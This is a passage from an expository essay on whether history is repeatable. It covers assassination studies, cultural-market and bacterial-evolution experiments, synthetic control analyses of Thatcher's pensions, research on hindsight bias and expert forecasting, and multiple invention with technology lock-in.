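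Zaks (2020) goes further in *Updating Bayesian(s)*, arguing that the method currently introduces more bias than it corrects. Bennett, Charman and Fairfield replied in *Understanding Bayesianism* that Zaks had misunderstood several of the method's principles, including how to handle overlapping explanations. Overlap is a problem for historians because Bayes' rule in this form requires mutually exclusive explanations, and a minister and his engineers may each have had some influence. The usual solution is to add mixed explanations to the list, but each one requires more probabilities that nobody can measure.

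The numbers are most useful for identifying which judgements people disagree about. In their 2025 paper, Fairfield and Charman re-examined Vormedal and colleagues' study of why large oil companies supported moderate climate policies after 2015. Vormedal and colleagues had concluded that the companies wanted an advantage for their natural gas over coal, which emits more carbon. The main rival explanation was that the companies hoped to head off stricter rules. In 2015 five European companies had written to the United Nations asking for a price on carbon and mentioning their growing gas production. Vormedal and colleagues could not see how supporting a carbon price would have protected the companies from Europe's tightening targets. Fairfield and Charman thought it might have, by establishing carbon pricing as the accepted approach, so they gave the letter only 4 decibels in favour of the study's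 explanation. A reader who rejects that figure can see that the judgement to dispute is whether supporting a carbon price could have protected the companies. Fairfield and Charman's analysis of the evidence as a whole also departed from the study's conclusion.

The same is true of the railway. A sceptic might object that engineers' committees often reversed themselves, and raise the chance of the broad-gauge vote under the backup explanation from 5 to 15 per cent. The odds that the minister's choice was decisive would fall from 6:1 to 2:1. The dispute would then be about how often such committees changed their minds, which historians could investigate in the records of other railways.

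## Can experiments and comparisons show how repeatable history is?

Many countries built railways, so a historian can check how often engineers' committees changed their minds. Most supposed turning points have no such set of similar cases. Some researchers have still come close to rerunning events by finding ones that luck decided, starting the same process several times, or combining other cases to approximate the one that never happened.

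### Assassins who hit and assassins who missed

Benjamin Disraeli declared after Abraham Lincoln's death in 1865 that "assassination has never changed the history of the world". This is hard to test, because people tend to attack leaders in times of crisis, when change may be coming anyway. Jones and Olken (2007), in *Hit or Miss?*, therefore compared leaders whom assassins killed with leaders who survived an attempt. Whether a leader survives is often a matter of luck. In 1939 Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb exploded that would probably have killed him. Bad weather had prevented him from flying, so he had to leave to catch a train. In 1976 a grenade bounced off the chest of Idi Amin, the Ugandan dictator, and killed bystanders.

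Jones and Olken searched three American newspapers for attempts to assassinate national leaders between 1875 and 2004, leaving out coups and plots that never led to an attack. They found 298. In 251 of these, the assassin fired a gun or set off a bomb, and 59 leaders died.

The success of an assassination attempt depended partly on the weapon. Attempts with guns killed the target about 30 per cent of the time, and those with explosives only 7 per cent. Jones and Olken adjusted for the weapon and for the number of attempts in the same year. They also compared countries where attempts succeeded with countries where they failed, using eight characteristics measured beforehand, including democracy, war, and the leader's age and time in office. Only population differed significantly, and one difference in eight could easily be chance. This makes it reasonable to treat success as nearly random,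 though some unmeasured difference could remain. For example, a government that protects its leader badly might also be closer to collapse.

Countries were 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy in the year after an autocrat was assassinated than in the year after a failed attempt. Ten years later, countries whose autocrat had been killed were 19 points more likely to be democracies, although most of this gap had disappeared after twenty years. The deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect on institutions. The future of an autocracy therefore seems to depend more on who is in charge than the future of a democracy does.

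The results for war are less certain. Killing a leader seemed to intensify small conflicts already under way and shorten large ones, but both findings rest on few cases and are only marginally significant. Jones and Olken found no effect on whether new wars began. They remark that this result, taken literally, suggests the First World War might have started even if Archduke Franz Ferdinand had survived. He isn't in their data because he was an heir, not a ruler. A sample of 59 deaths could also miss a rare but enormous effect, such as the one Lebow believes the assassination had in 1914.

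The comparison measures the gap between what follows successful and failed attacks, so the failures could account for part of it. An autocrat who survives an attack, for example, may crack down on the opposition. When Jones and Olken tried to separate the effects of successful and failed attacks, most of the gap seemed to come from the leaders' deaths. They call this analysis more speculative because it relies on a comparison with years in which nobody attacked the leader.

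### Eight charts from the same songs

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) could restart the process they were studying as often as they liked. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, to listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download any they wanted. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how many times earlier participants in their own "world" had downloaded each song. Each of the two experiments had eight such worlds, which all began with no downloads, and the researchers assigned people to them at random.

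A song's popularity among people who chose independently served as a measure of its quality. In the other worlds, visible download counts made the hits bigger and harder to predict. Both effects were stronger in the second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them across the screen.

In every world with download counts, success was spread more unequally across songs than when people chose independently. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The coarse outcome, that a few songs would dominate, was therefore highly repeatable, but the fine outcome, which songs would dominate, was much less so. Even perfect knowledge of the songs and listeners would not have removed this uncertainty, because the worlds had the same songs and equivalent groups of listeners. Repeating the experiment with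 people of quite different backgrounds and tastes gave similar results.

In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts then tested whether a market could recover from a false start. In an experiment with 12,207 participants, they inverted the song rankings so that unpopular songs appeared popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. The very best songs climbed back, so in counterfactual terms quality acted as a redirecting force only when it was unusually high.

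Salganik and colleagues expect influence to be stronger in real markets, where there are advertisers and critics and people talk to one another. Their results are most relevant where many people copy earlier choices, as users of competing technical standards often do, and less relevant to a cabinet, where a few people who know each other can argue until they agree.

### Replaying bacterial evolution

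The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould thought that if we could replay the history of life from some early point, it would turn out very differently. Others expect it would turn out much the same, since unrelated species often evolve similar solutions. National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations* describes an experiment that replays evolution on a small scale. In 1988 Richard Lenski of Michigan State University started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single ancestor, and his laboratory has moved them to fresh sugary broth every day since.

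The broth also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. After about 33,000 generations (15 years), one population evolved the ability to use it and grew several times larger. None of the other eleven populations had done so after 70,000 generations, according to *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli in a novel citrate-only resource*.

One success in twelve could have been a rare event that might have happened in any population at any time, or it could have depended on something that had happened earlier in that population. Lenski's team had frozen samples along the way, so they could revive bacteria from different dates and let them evolve again. *Historical contingency in the evolution of E. coli* (The Panda's Thumb, 2008) quotes the results. No citrate users appeared among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells from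 60 samples of the first 15,000 generations. Later samples were significantly more likely to produce them. By generation 20,000, then, some earlier mutation had made the ability easier to evolve, long before any difference was visible.

Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, reject this interpretation. When they grew another strain of *E. coli* with citrate as its only source of carbon, bacteria that could use it appeared within 12 to 100 generations. Such bacteria also appeared within a week or two when they used Lenski's broth but moved the bacteria weekly instead of daily. Lenski's strain has a broken gene that makes full use of citrate harder, and Minnich and Hovde think all twelve populations would probably have evolved the ability quickly if he had started with their strain.

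They also estimate that the necessary mutations had a combined chance of about 1 in 100 trillion per cell. By their count, it took roughly that many cells to produce one citrate user, so a special history isn't needed to explain a single success. At that rate, the 8.4 trillion ancestral cells would have produced only 0.08 citrate users on average, so their failure to produce any is weak evidence for contingency. But a constant chance per cell doesn't explain why later samples did better than earlier ones, and that comparison is the main evidence for contingency.

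Lenski and others reply that experiments under different conditions are irrelevant to what happened in his flasks. Both sides can be right, because they are answering different questions. The outcome depended on earlier events in one population with Lenski's strain and daily routine, but it was close to inevitable with a different strain or a longer wait between transfers. Anyone who claims that history would or wouldn't repeat itself therefore has to specify what stays the same in the replay. For a political decision, that could be the cabinet, the crisis or only the country.

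### A stand-in for Thatcher's Britain

Countries can't be frozen and revived, but economists have a way to imitate the untreated case. The synthetic control method combines several places that did not experience an event into a weighted average that closely matches the affected place beforehand. If the match is good, the average's later course is an estimate of what would have happened without the event:

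estimated effect in year t = Y(t) − [w₁Y₁(t) + w₂Y₂(t) + … + wₙYₙ(t)]

Y(t) is the actual outcome, Y₁(t) to Yₙ(t) are the outcomes in the comparison places, and w₁ to wₙ are their weights, which can't be negative and must add up to 1.

*Contrasting and combining the historical counterfactual method and the synthetic control method* (Podestà and Madia, 2025) illustrates this with a tobacco control programme that California began in 1989. The stand-in for California combines Colorado, Connecticut, Montana, Nevada and Utah. Its cigarette sales per person nearly match California's from 1970 to 1988. After that, the stand-in's sales kept declining slowly, while California's fell sharply.

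Podestà and Madia then ask whether British pensions would have suffered severe cuts if Margaret Thatcher had not become prime minister in 1979. Britain's score on an index of pension generosity, which includes the share of earnings that a pension replaces, fell from 11.1 in 1979 to 10.2 in 1989. Podestà (2018), in *Was Pierson right?*, had built a stand-in for Britain from a weighted average of Finland (63.5 per cent), France (22.9 per cent), Australia (9.5 per cent) and Canada (4.2 per cent). The stand-in's score stayed within 0.3 points of Britain's every year from 1971 to 1979. After that, pensions in the stand-in became more generous.

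To see whether chance could produce such a gap, Podestà repeated the calculation for each of the other countries as if it had elected Thatcher. Relative to how well each country's stand-in had fitted before 1980, Britain's gap was the second largest of 17, behind Belgium's. A country picked at random would rank in the top two about 12 per cent of the time, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong.

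The result also depends on how broadly one defines the outcome. On an index covering unemployment and sickness benefits as well as pensions, Britain ended the period at 26.2 and its stand-in at 31.5. But this stand-in had matched Britain less closely beforehand, and several other countries had larger relative gaps. Podestà concludes that the welfare state survived largely unchanged and that this settles the argument over whether the governing party mattered. This goes too far, because a poorly fitting stand-in could fail to reveal a real effect.

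For the historical half of their analysis, Podestà and Madia trace the steps to the 1986 reform, which let people leave the state earnings-related pension for a personal one. After the 1983 election Thatcher strengthened her Policy Unit, which proposed abolishing the state scheme. The public, employers and pension funds objected, and the government kept the scheme in a reduced role. The Labour leader, Neil Kinnock, had promised to reverse any major changes. Podestà and Madia conclude that the reform required a Thatcher government.

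Their evidence shows that a Labour government would probably not have passed it, but is little help in judging whether another Conservative prime minister would have, because in both halves of the analysis they imagine the whole party losing. They also argue that the Policy Unit would never have existed under Labour, but by their own chronology it already existed when Thatcher strengthened it.

The two methods still complement each other. Synthetic control can't separate the effects of the 1979 and 1983 elections, because Thatcher had already governed for four years by 1983, leaving no unaffected period just before the second election to match. Tracing the decisions can do this, but it has no equivalent of the close match before 1979 to show that other influences are under control.

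### From many cases to one decision

Synthetic control works best when a decision affects one place but not similar ones, and changes something that statisticians measure every year. Brexit roughly fits these conditions. Di Pace, Mangiante and Masolo (2025), in *Brexit and the Cost of Living*, estimate that British prices rose about 7 percentage points more than those of a stand-in. That estimate concerns the consequences of leaving the European Union and can't show whether the referendum could easily have gone the other way.

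The method fails for most decisions about war. Podestà and Madia consider using the number of troops sent to Iraq to test whether the 2003 invasion depended on George W. Bush. None of the comparison countries in their example had troops there, so any weighted average of them is zero, and the estimated number of American troops without Bush would automatically be zero too. Military spending doesn't work either, because the United States spent more than every possible comparison country, and an average can't exceed the largest value in it. For the crisis of 1914, the necessary yearly figures don't exist.

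Averages from many cases also don't show whether a particular outcome was contingent. Suppose killing an autocrat never prevents a move to democracy that would have followed a failed attempt. Jones and Olken's 13 points would then mean that about one killing in eight produced a move to democracy within a year that would not have followed a failed attempt, but would not identify which ones. A historian studying a particular dictator could use that figure as a starting point, then search the documents for signs that the case was unusual, such as a chosen successor who favoured elections.

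As with the interwar democracies, the cases may also influence one another, whereas a real rerun of a decision would need people who had not learned from the first one. If British pension cuts encouraged or discouraged reformers in Finland, the stand-in would no longer represent a world without Thatcher.

### Simulated reruns

Computer simulations seem to avoid this problem, because programmers can restart them at will. In 2023, Wenyue Hua and colleagues released WarAgent, a system in which language models play the governments involved in historical conflicts, including both world wars. Hua's team judged it partly by how closely the simulated alliances and declarations of war matched the real ones.

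Such a match doesn't validate the system's answers about what might have been. Language models are trained on many accounts of the First World War, so a model may reproduce the war from those accounts. Disguising the countries' names helps only if the model can't identify the war from other details, such as the alliances and the assassination of an archduke. Running the simulation a thousand times would measure how much the model's answers vary, which may be very different from how much history could have varied.

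Decisions made after a model's training data ends would provide a fairer test, but they too show only the one course that people took. To check whether a simulation gets the spread of possible outcomes right, researchers would need a process that has run several times, such as the eight music worlds, with results the model has never seen. Success would be encouraging for simulations of crowds, but it would not show whether a model can imitate a particular chancellor in July 1914.

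## Why does the past look more inevitable than it was?

Anyone who asks whether a decision in July 1914 mattered already knows that a war followed. Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an outcome as more predictable once one knows it happened. It can distort the results of every method described so far, because each requires estimating how likely something was beforehand.

### A war in Nepal

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured hindsight bias in three experiments published in 1975 and reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). In the first, students in Israel read a 150-word passage about an obscure war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas numbered only about 12,000, but they fought bravely in mountains that suited them, while the British commanders were used to the plains.

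One group read a passage and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Four other groups read the same passage with a final sentence added that presented one of the outcomes as true. The added sentence was false for three of these groups. Each group in the table had 20 members.

| Outcome | Estimate by readers who knew no outcome | Estimate by readers who believed this one had happened |
|---|---|---|
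| British victory (the true outcome) | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Fischhoff also used a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. In all 24 comparisons, learning of an outcome raised its estimated probability, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

Readers' beliefs about the outcome also affected which facts they judged relevant. The passage mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won rated this fact's relevance at 5.8 out of 7, compared with 4.3 among those who knew no outcome and 4.1 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won. Fischhoff quotes the historian R. H. Tawney's complaint that historians make an existing order look inevitable by "dragging into prominence the forces which have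 triumphed".

But some of this increase may be justified, because an outcome is evidence about how likely it was. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, give the example of an urn containing an unknown mixture of red and blue balls. Someone draws one ball at a time, replacing it each time, and gets two reds and two blues in the first four draws, then a blue in the fifth. If every mixture was equally likely at the start, the fifth draw should raise the estimated chance of drawing blue from 50 to 57 per cent. Similarly, a British victory is some reason to think that the British had the better chance, but nobody can say how large the increase should be for a war that happened only once.

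Fischhoff's other two experiments avoid this difficulty because their questions had known answers. In the second, 80 students learned an outcome but had to respond as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates for that outcome were still 9.2 points higher, on average, than those of students who didn't know it. In the third, students had to guess what others who knew no outcome had said, and overestimated by 8.7 points. This is close to a historian's task of working out how a situation looked to people at the time.

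In the second experiment, the effect was nearly absent for one event. Students who were told that the British had won but asked to ignore it gave that outcome a 30 per cent chance, almost the same as the 29 per cent from students who had not been told the outcome. Fischhoff could find no explanation except sampling error, and the effect was much clearer for the other events.

### Misremembered forecasts

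People also misremember their own predictions. Early in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of 15 possible outcomes of President Nixon's upcoming visit to China, such as a meeting with Mao, and 15 of his visit to the Soviet Union. After the trips, they unexpectedly asked the same students to recall or reconstruct their original estimates, and then to say which events they thought had happened.

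When students believed an event had happened, about three-quarters of them generally remembered giving it a higher probability than they had. The bias was more common after a longer delay, affecting 67 per cent of students after two weeks and 84 per cent after three to six months.

As a result, the students remembered the past as less surprising than it had been. They later reported that 10 per cent of the events they had originally given no chance had happened. Yet almost none of the events they remembered rating below 30 per cent had happened. Fischhoff and Beyth point out that these memory errors make it harder to learn from mistakes. Someone who gave an event a 30 per cent chance but remembers giving it 50 per cent may decide to prepare for events that seem 50 per cent likely next time, and be unprepared when another event they rated at 30 per cent happens.

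The effect was much weaker for things that didn't happen. Only 57 per cent of students tended to remember giving these a lower probability than they actually gave, a result that could easily be due to chance. Fischhoff and Beyth suggest that people may pay less attention to news that something hasn't happened. They also note that Nixon's trips produced fewer concrete results than many observers had expected, so the students may have remembered being surprised.

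### How large is the effect?

Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, distinguish three forms of the bias: misremembering a forecast ("I said it would happen"), believing that an event was inevitable ("it had to happen"), and believing that one could have foreseen it ("I knew it would happen"). The second matters most for judging contingency, and it seems to depend mainly on how good an explanation people can find. Even a surprising outcome can produce a strong bias once somebody has explained it convincingly, which puts historians at risk because their job is to explain outcomes.

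Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues' 2004 meta-analysis of 95 studies found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. This means that about 65 per cent of people who don't know the outcome give it a lower probability than a typical person who does.

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online register of replications, lists a success by Chen and colleagues (2021), with 890 participants and an effect of 0.60, and two failed studies. One of these, Seda and colleagues' *Hindsight Bias* (2025), tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference in its main analysis and an effect of only 0.12 when it combined all the comparisons. The other, by Pinto (2024), has a similar title and reports its result in nearly the same words, so the two may not be independent.

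The bias is well established on average, but its size varies widely and it doesn't distort every judgement, so historians can't correct for it by subtracting a standard 10 points from every estimate.

Evidence conflicts on whether experts are less prone to hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs report that a 1991 meta-analysis found less bias among experts, while Guilbault's larger one found no relationship between expertise and bias.

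### Experts and their theories

Experts also have theories to defend. In studies published in 1998 and 1999, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists in history and international affairs how strongly they believed in general theories, then showed them counterfactuals that threatened those theories. One theory was that states always join forces against any state that becomes too powerful, which implies that Hitler was bound to fail. A believer should be troubled by the suggestion that Germany would have won the Battle of Britain if Göring had kept bombing airfields and radar stations.

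An expert can resist such a suggestion by denying that Göring might have continued the raids, by denying that Germany would then have won the battle, or by accepting both points and insisting that Hitler would still have lost in the end. Experts committed to the theory used all three defences more than other experts did. The third was the most popular and is also the hardest to test, because it doesn't specify when Hitler would have lost.

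This doesn't prove that they were biased. If the theory is well supported, it is a good reason to doubt stories in which Germany dominates Europe. Experts' reactions to their own failed forecasts are more revealing, because Tetlock found that many then embraced close calls. Some had predicted in 1988 that the Soviet Communist Party would become more authoritarian over the next five years. They later argued that they had almost been right, because the hardliners' coup of August 1991 had nearly succeeded. Experts who had expected white rule to continue in South Africa said that it could easily have continued without two exceptional leaders, F. W. de Klerk and Nelson Mandela.

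Others argued that the conditions for their forecast had never been met, that the predicted event was merely late, or that politics was too unpredictable for one failure to count against a theory. Experts whose forecasts had failed rated how sound their understanding of the underlying forces had been, giving averages of 6.3 to 7.1 out of 9, depending on the subject. Those whose forecasts had succeeded gave averages of 6.5 to 7.6.

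Any one of these defences may be correct. The 1991 plotters did detain Gorbachev and send tanks into Moscow, though their coup collapsed within three days. The problem is that experts applied a double standard, dismissing close calls that threatened their theories and accepting those that rescued them. Both habits were most common among experts with a high "need for closure", a preference for definite answers over ambiguity. Experts who strongly defended their failed forecasts also tended to stay confident in their views, while those who didn't defend them became less confident.

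### The Cuban missile crisis, day by day

In 2001 Tetlock and Lebow published experiments on whether thinking about alternatives would weaken experts' sense of inevitability. They asked specialists to look back at the Cuban missile crisis and estimate, for each day, how likely it then was to end peacefully or violently. The answers form two curves:

- The **inevitability curve** shows the estimated probability of a peaceful ending. It reaches 100 per cent on the day when the expert thinks peace became certain.
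- The **impossibility curve** shows the estimated probability of all the more violent endings together. It reaches zero on the day when the expert thinks they became impossible.

The crisis had to end one way or the other, so the two figures for any day should add up to 100 per cent.

Some of the experts first considered specific ways the crisis might have turned violent. In another version of the exercise, 34 experts divided the violent endings into smaller and smaller groups, which psychologists call unpacking. They separated fighting confined to the Caribbean from fighting that spread further, then endings with fewer than 100 casualties from those with more, and finally conventional from nuclear war. In both versions, experts who did the exercise thought violence had remained possible for longer than the other experts did.

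This seems to be a cure for hindsight bias, but it can produce the opposite error. The following invented figures show how. Suppose an expert is judging 22 October, the day Kennedy announced the blockade, and gives a peaceful ending a 70 per cent chance and any violent ending 30 per cent. Asked about each violent ending separately, the same expert might answer:

| Ending | Estimated chance |
|---|---|
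| Peaceful | 70% |
| Fighting in the Caribbean, fewer than 100 casualties | 16% |
| Fighting in the Caribbean, 100 casualties or more | 14% |
| Wider conventional war | 12% |
| Nuclear war | 6% |
| **Total** | **118%** |

The estimates for the violent endings now add up to 48 per cent instead of 30, although there is no new evidence. Each estimate seems reasonable by itself, but they can't all be right.

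One reason is that details make a story more convincing. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, forecasters rated a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in US-Soviet relations as more likely than a break in relations for any reason. The first can't be more likely, because the second includes every case of it. A historian who describes a nuclear exchange over Cuba hour by hour may make it seem more probable in the same way.

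We can't tell from the total which estimate was wrong. The expert may have given violence only 30 per cent at first because some routes to war didn't come to mind, in which case unpacking improved the estimate. Dividing every figure by 1.18 makes them add up to 100 and puts the chance of violence at 41 per cent, but this is a compromise between the two answers. A fairer procedure would also unpack the peaceful endings, into a public deal, a secret deal and a Soviet retreat without a deal, so that both estimates gain equally from the added detail.

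Experts with a low need for closure changed their estimates the most. They were more willing than those with a high need for closure to accept that the crisis could have ended differently, but also more likely to give probabilities that didn't add up.

### Could people at the time tell what would matter?

Historians can't always rely on contemporaries to identify turning points. The philosopher Arthur Danto argued in 1965 that people often can't recognise them at the time, because an event's significance depends on what comes later. Nobody in 1618 could have written that the Thirty Years War had begun. In Cosmos' *Historical significance is extremely difficult to predict*, the sociologist Duncan Watts gives the example of the storming of the Bastille, which was one event among many in the summer of 1789 and whose full importance emerged only months or years later.

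Watts, the historian Matthew Connelly and their colleagues tested Danto's idea in *Predicting history* (Risi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019). According to Penn Engineering, they used two million declassified State Department cables from 1973 to 1979 and a later collection of the 0.1 per cent that had proved most historically important. They trained machine-learning models to pick out the important cables.

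The models found some of the documents that historians considered important, but they missed many and flagged many others that historians had not considered important. Both kinds of error grew as the number of documents increased. Risi and colleagues conclude that claims that a current event is "historic" are likely to be spurious, and that many events later seen as historic attract little attention when they happen.

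Important cables are hard to identify partly because they are rare. Suppose a model found 90 per cent of the 2,000 important cables and wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of the rest. It would find 1,800 important cables but also flag about 20,000 unimportant ones, so only about 8 per cent of the cables it flagged would be important. An official who reads a day's cables faces the same problem.

However, the study's measure of importance may itself reflect hindsight, because the people who chose the 0.1 per cent knew what had happened since. They might have left out a cable about a war that nearly broke out because there was no war to explain. The results therefore show that it is hard to predict what later historians will value, but not necessarily that it is hard to predict which decisions will make a difference.

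### What helps?

Fischhoff's second experiment showed that telling people to ignore what they know does little to reduce hindsight bias. It works better to have them consider the opposite by explaining how a different outcome could have come about. Roese and Vohs describe a 1988 study in which doctors read a patient's symptoms and learned the correct diagnosis. Doctors who also had to give a reason for each possible diagnosis showed less hindsight bias, though they still showed some.

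Counterfactuals can also make hindsight bias worse. "She would have won if she had trained harder" describes a different result, but it also neatly explains her defeat, which then seems inevitable. Roese and Vohs recommend considering no more than two or three alternative explanations, because people who struggle to think of ten may conclude that the alternatives were far-fetched. This seems to conflict with Tetlock and Lebow's finding that more alternatives made violence seem more likely. The results may differ because Tetlock and Lebow's experts knew the crisis well and had categories to work through, which made it easy to think of other routes to war.

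Forecasts written at the time don't depend on memory. Letters, betting odds and insurance rates can record what people expected. Ferguson found that the prices of the great powers' bonds in London barely moved until late July 1914, which suggests that investors did not see a general war coming. But this doesn't show that the war could have been avoided. If Schroeder is right that it had become almost unavoidable, the investors were wrong. Old forecasts can be used to test claims that everyone could see what was coming, and are more useful when the forecasters have a known record. Fischhoff and Beyth's students, for example, were generally accurate but underestimated the chance of unlikely events.

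Another approach is to hide the outcome from the people judging how likely it was, as Fischhoff did with his first group. This works only for events they don't recognise, so it wouldn't work for the missile crisis unless somebody could disguise it. The judges also depend on whoever selects the evidence. Fischhoff took his passage on Nepal from a history written by someone who knew the British had won. Roberta Wohlstetter, who studied the attack on Pearl Harbor, observed that "after the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear". A fair test would give the judges everything that reached a decision-maker's desk by a certain date, including the reports that turned out to be irrelevant.

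Even when the outcome is hidden, experts can protect their theories unless they state beforehand what would change their minds. Someone predicting a Soviet crackdown in 1988 could specify whether a failed coup would count for the prediction, against it or neither. Historians can do something similar before they open an archive, because many of their claims imply predictions about what it contains. *Predicting The Past* (2026) gives the example of Britain's First World War debts to the United States. At least one historian had concluded that the issue effectively ceased to matter in 1940, as Churchill and Roosevelt became close. Records from both countries have since shown that the debts caused diplomatic tension for decades afterwards. A historian who thinks a minister's decision was crucial can write down, before looking, which plans or votes would reveal a backup.

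## Did inventors decide what was invented, or only when?

Elisha Gray is one of the clearest examples of a backup inventor. On 14 February 1876, he and Alexander Graham Bell both filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office, Bell only a few hours earlier. Western Union owned the rights to Gray's work and fought Bell's company over them until 1879, when Bell's side won. If Bell had given up that January, Americans would almost certainly still have had much the same kind of telephone at about the same time, but perhaps from Western Union.

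A choice can affect whether a technology arrives, when it arrives, what form it takes and who controls it. Bell's patent filing had a large effect on who controlled the telephone but almost none on whether people had one. People who call a technology inevitable usually have evidence that somebody would have invented it, and then assume that its date, design and owner were inevitable too.

### Simultaneous discovery

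In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made independently at about the same time. They concluded, according to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions exist and don't depend on a single inventor. The sociologist Robert Merton (1963) wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" as knowledge and tools accumulate and a social or scientific need draws many researchers to the same problem. He counted the theory's own history as evidence for it, because people had been independently rediscovering the theory for more than a century.

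Merton went further in 1961. In a passage that *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes, he held that all discoveries are in principle multiples, and that those made only once are the ones that need special explanation. Scientists usually drop a problem when they read that somebody has solved it, so publishing a discovery can hide the fact that others would have made it too. The chemist Henry Cavendish kept many of his findings to himself, and others later made them again. But if every discovery made only once counts as a multiple that was cut short, no evidence could count against the theory.

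The lists also treat unlike things as the same. Ione (1999), in *Multiple Discovery*, defines a multiple as two or more people independently expressing a "similar" theory or invention, so the count depends on how similar they must be. Brian Potter, in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, distinguishes workable descriptions, serious attempts, and successes or near-successes. Julius Lilienfeld patented a kind of transistor in 1926 but almost certainly couldn't have built a working one with the materials then available, whereas Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain both built jet engines that ran. Counting both cases as multiples puts a design on paper in the same category as a working machine.

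A list of multiples also leaves out the singletons, so it can't show how common multiples are. Potter therefore started from about 190 major inventions made between 1800 and 1970. In 105 he found more than one effort of some kind, and in 72, or 38 per cent, more than one success or near-success. That rate is high, but well short of Lemley's claim in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that different people invent almost all significant technologies simultaneously or nearly so. Potter's figure may be too high, because he left out plain copies but kept inventors who might have heard of each other's work.

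The rate for ordinary research is far lower. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviews several attempts to measure it and settles on 2 or 3 per cent of scientific papers. If the chance that somebody else will publish an idea is 2.5 per cent a year, the chance that nobody will for twenty years is 0.975²⁰, or about 60 per cent. Ideas that everyone can see are important attract more researchers. Many structural biologists, for example, work on the proteins that look most likely to earn citations. The yearly chance for such an idea might be 10 per cent, which would reduce the chance of a twenty-year gap to 12 per cent.

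Clancy concludes that the main ideas in human knowledge depended little on chance, that narrower ones depended on it more, and that the most fragile ideas are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards. Cold War mathematics supports his view. Around 1990, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem he had been stuck on for twenty years, and learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on such problems.

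### Inventions that came late

When two people make the same invention in the same decade, it shows that somebody would have made it in that decade, but it doesn't explain why nobody had made it fifty years earlier. Anaesthesia was one of these multiples. The chemist Humphry Davy suggested in 1800 that nitrous oxide might dull the pain of surgery, but hardly anyone followed this up until the 1840s, when three Americans, Crawford Long, Horace Wells and William Morton, each tried anaesthetic gases on patients within about four years of each other.

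Such cases seem to be rare. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) describes how Potter used the AI model Claude to check whether a wide range of inventions could have come earlier, and most could not. Powered flight needed a light, powerful engine, which made the late 1880s the earliest realistic date, and the Wright brothers flew only about fifteen years later, in 1903. The stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete came much longer after their earliest realistic dates.

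An invention can seem overdue if we overlook something it needed. Crawford (2019), writing on the history of technology blog The Roots of Progress, says we must check every part, material and manufacturing process, including whether people could have afforded the result. He thinks a practical bicycle probably did need cheap precision chains and inflatable tyres, which arrived only in the 1880s. But Karl von Drais's two-wheeler of 1817, which the rider pushed along with his feet, needed neither. It was made of wood with iron tyres, and inventors had already spent centuries trying to build human-powered carriages with four wheels. John Kay's flying shuttle of 1733 is a stronger example of an overdue invention, since it added little more than wood and string to a loom that weavers had used for thousands of years. Kay may have brought mechanical weaving forward by a long time, because not many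 others were working on the problem.

### How chance can settle the form

The economist Brian Arthur built a model of how one design can win by luck. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. People arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose whichever is worth more to them at that moment. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each technology also becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, which economists call increasing returns. This can happen because engineers improve it with experience, or because users benefit from having the same equipment as their neighbours.

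Suppose that people start by valuing their favourite at 10 and the other at 7.5, and that each adopter adds 1 to the value of the technology chosen. Eight people arrive:

| Arrival | Natural favourite | Choice | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | B | B | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | A | A | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | A | A | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | A | A | 4 | 1 |
| 6 | B | A | 5 | 1 |
| 7 | B | A | 6 | 1 |
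| 8 | B | A | 7 | 1 |

The sixth person prefers B, but A is now worth 7.5 + 4 = 11.5 to that person and B only 10 + 1 = 11. From then on everyone chooses A. If the same eight people arrive in reverse order, the first three prefer B and choose it. With B three ahead, the other five choose it too.

Until one technology leads by three, the lead rises or falls by one with each arrival, like a gambler's winnings on coin tosses. On these figures, the market locks in after nine arrivals on average, and each technology has an even chance. If A's supporters felt more strongly, so that B needed a lead of six to win them over, A's chance would be 6 ÷ (6 + 3), or two-thirds. An observer who knows everybody's tastes can therefore calculate the odds but can't predict the winner. Without increasing returns, chance variations in the order of arrivals would average out, and each technology would end up with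 about half the market.

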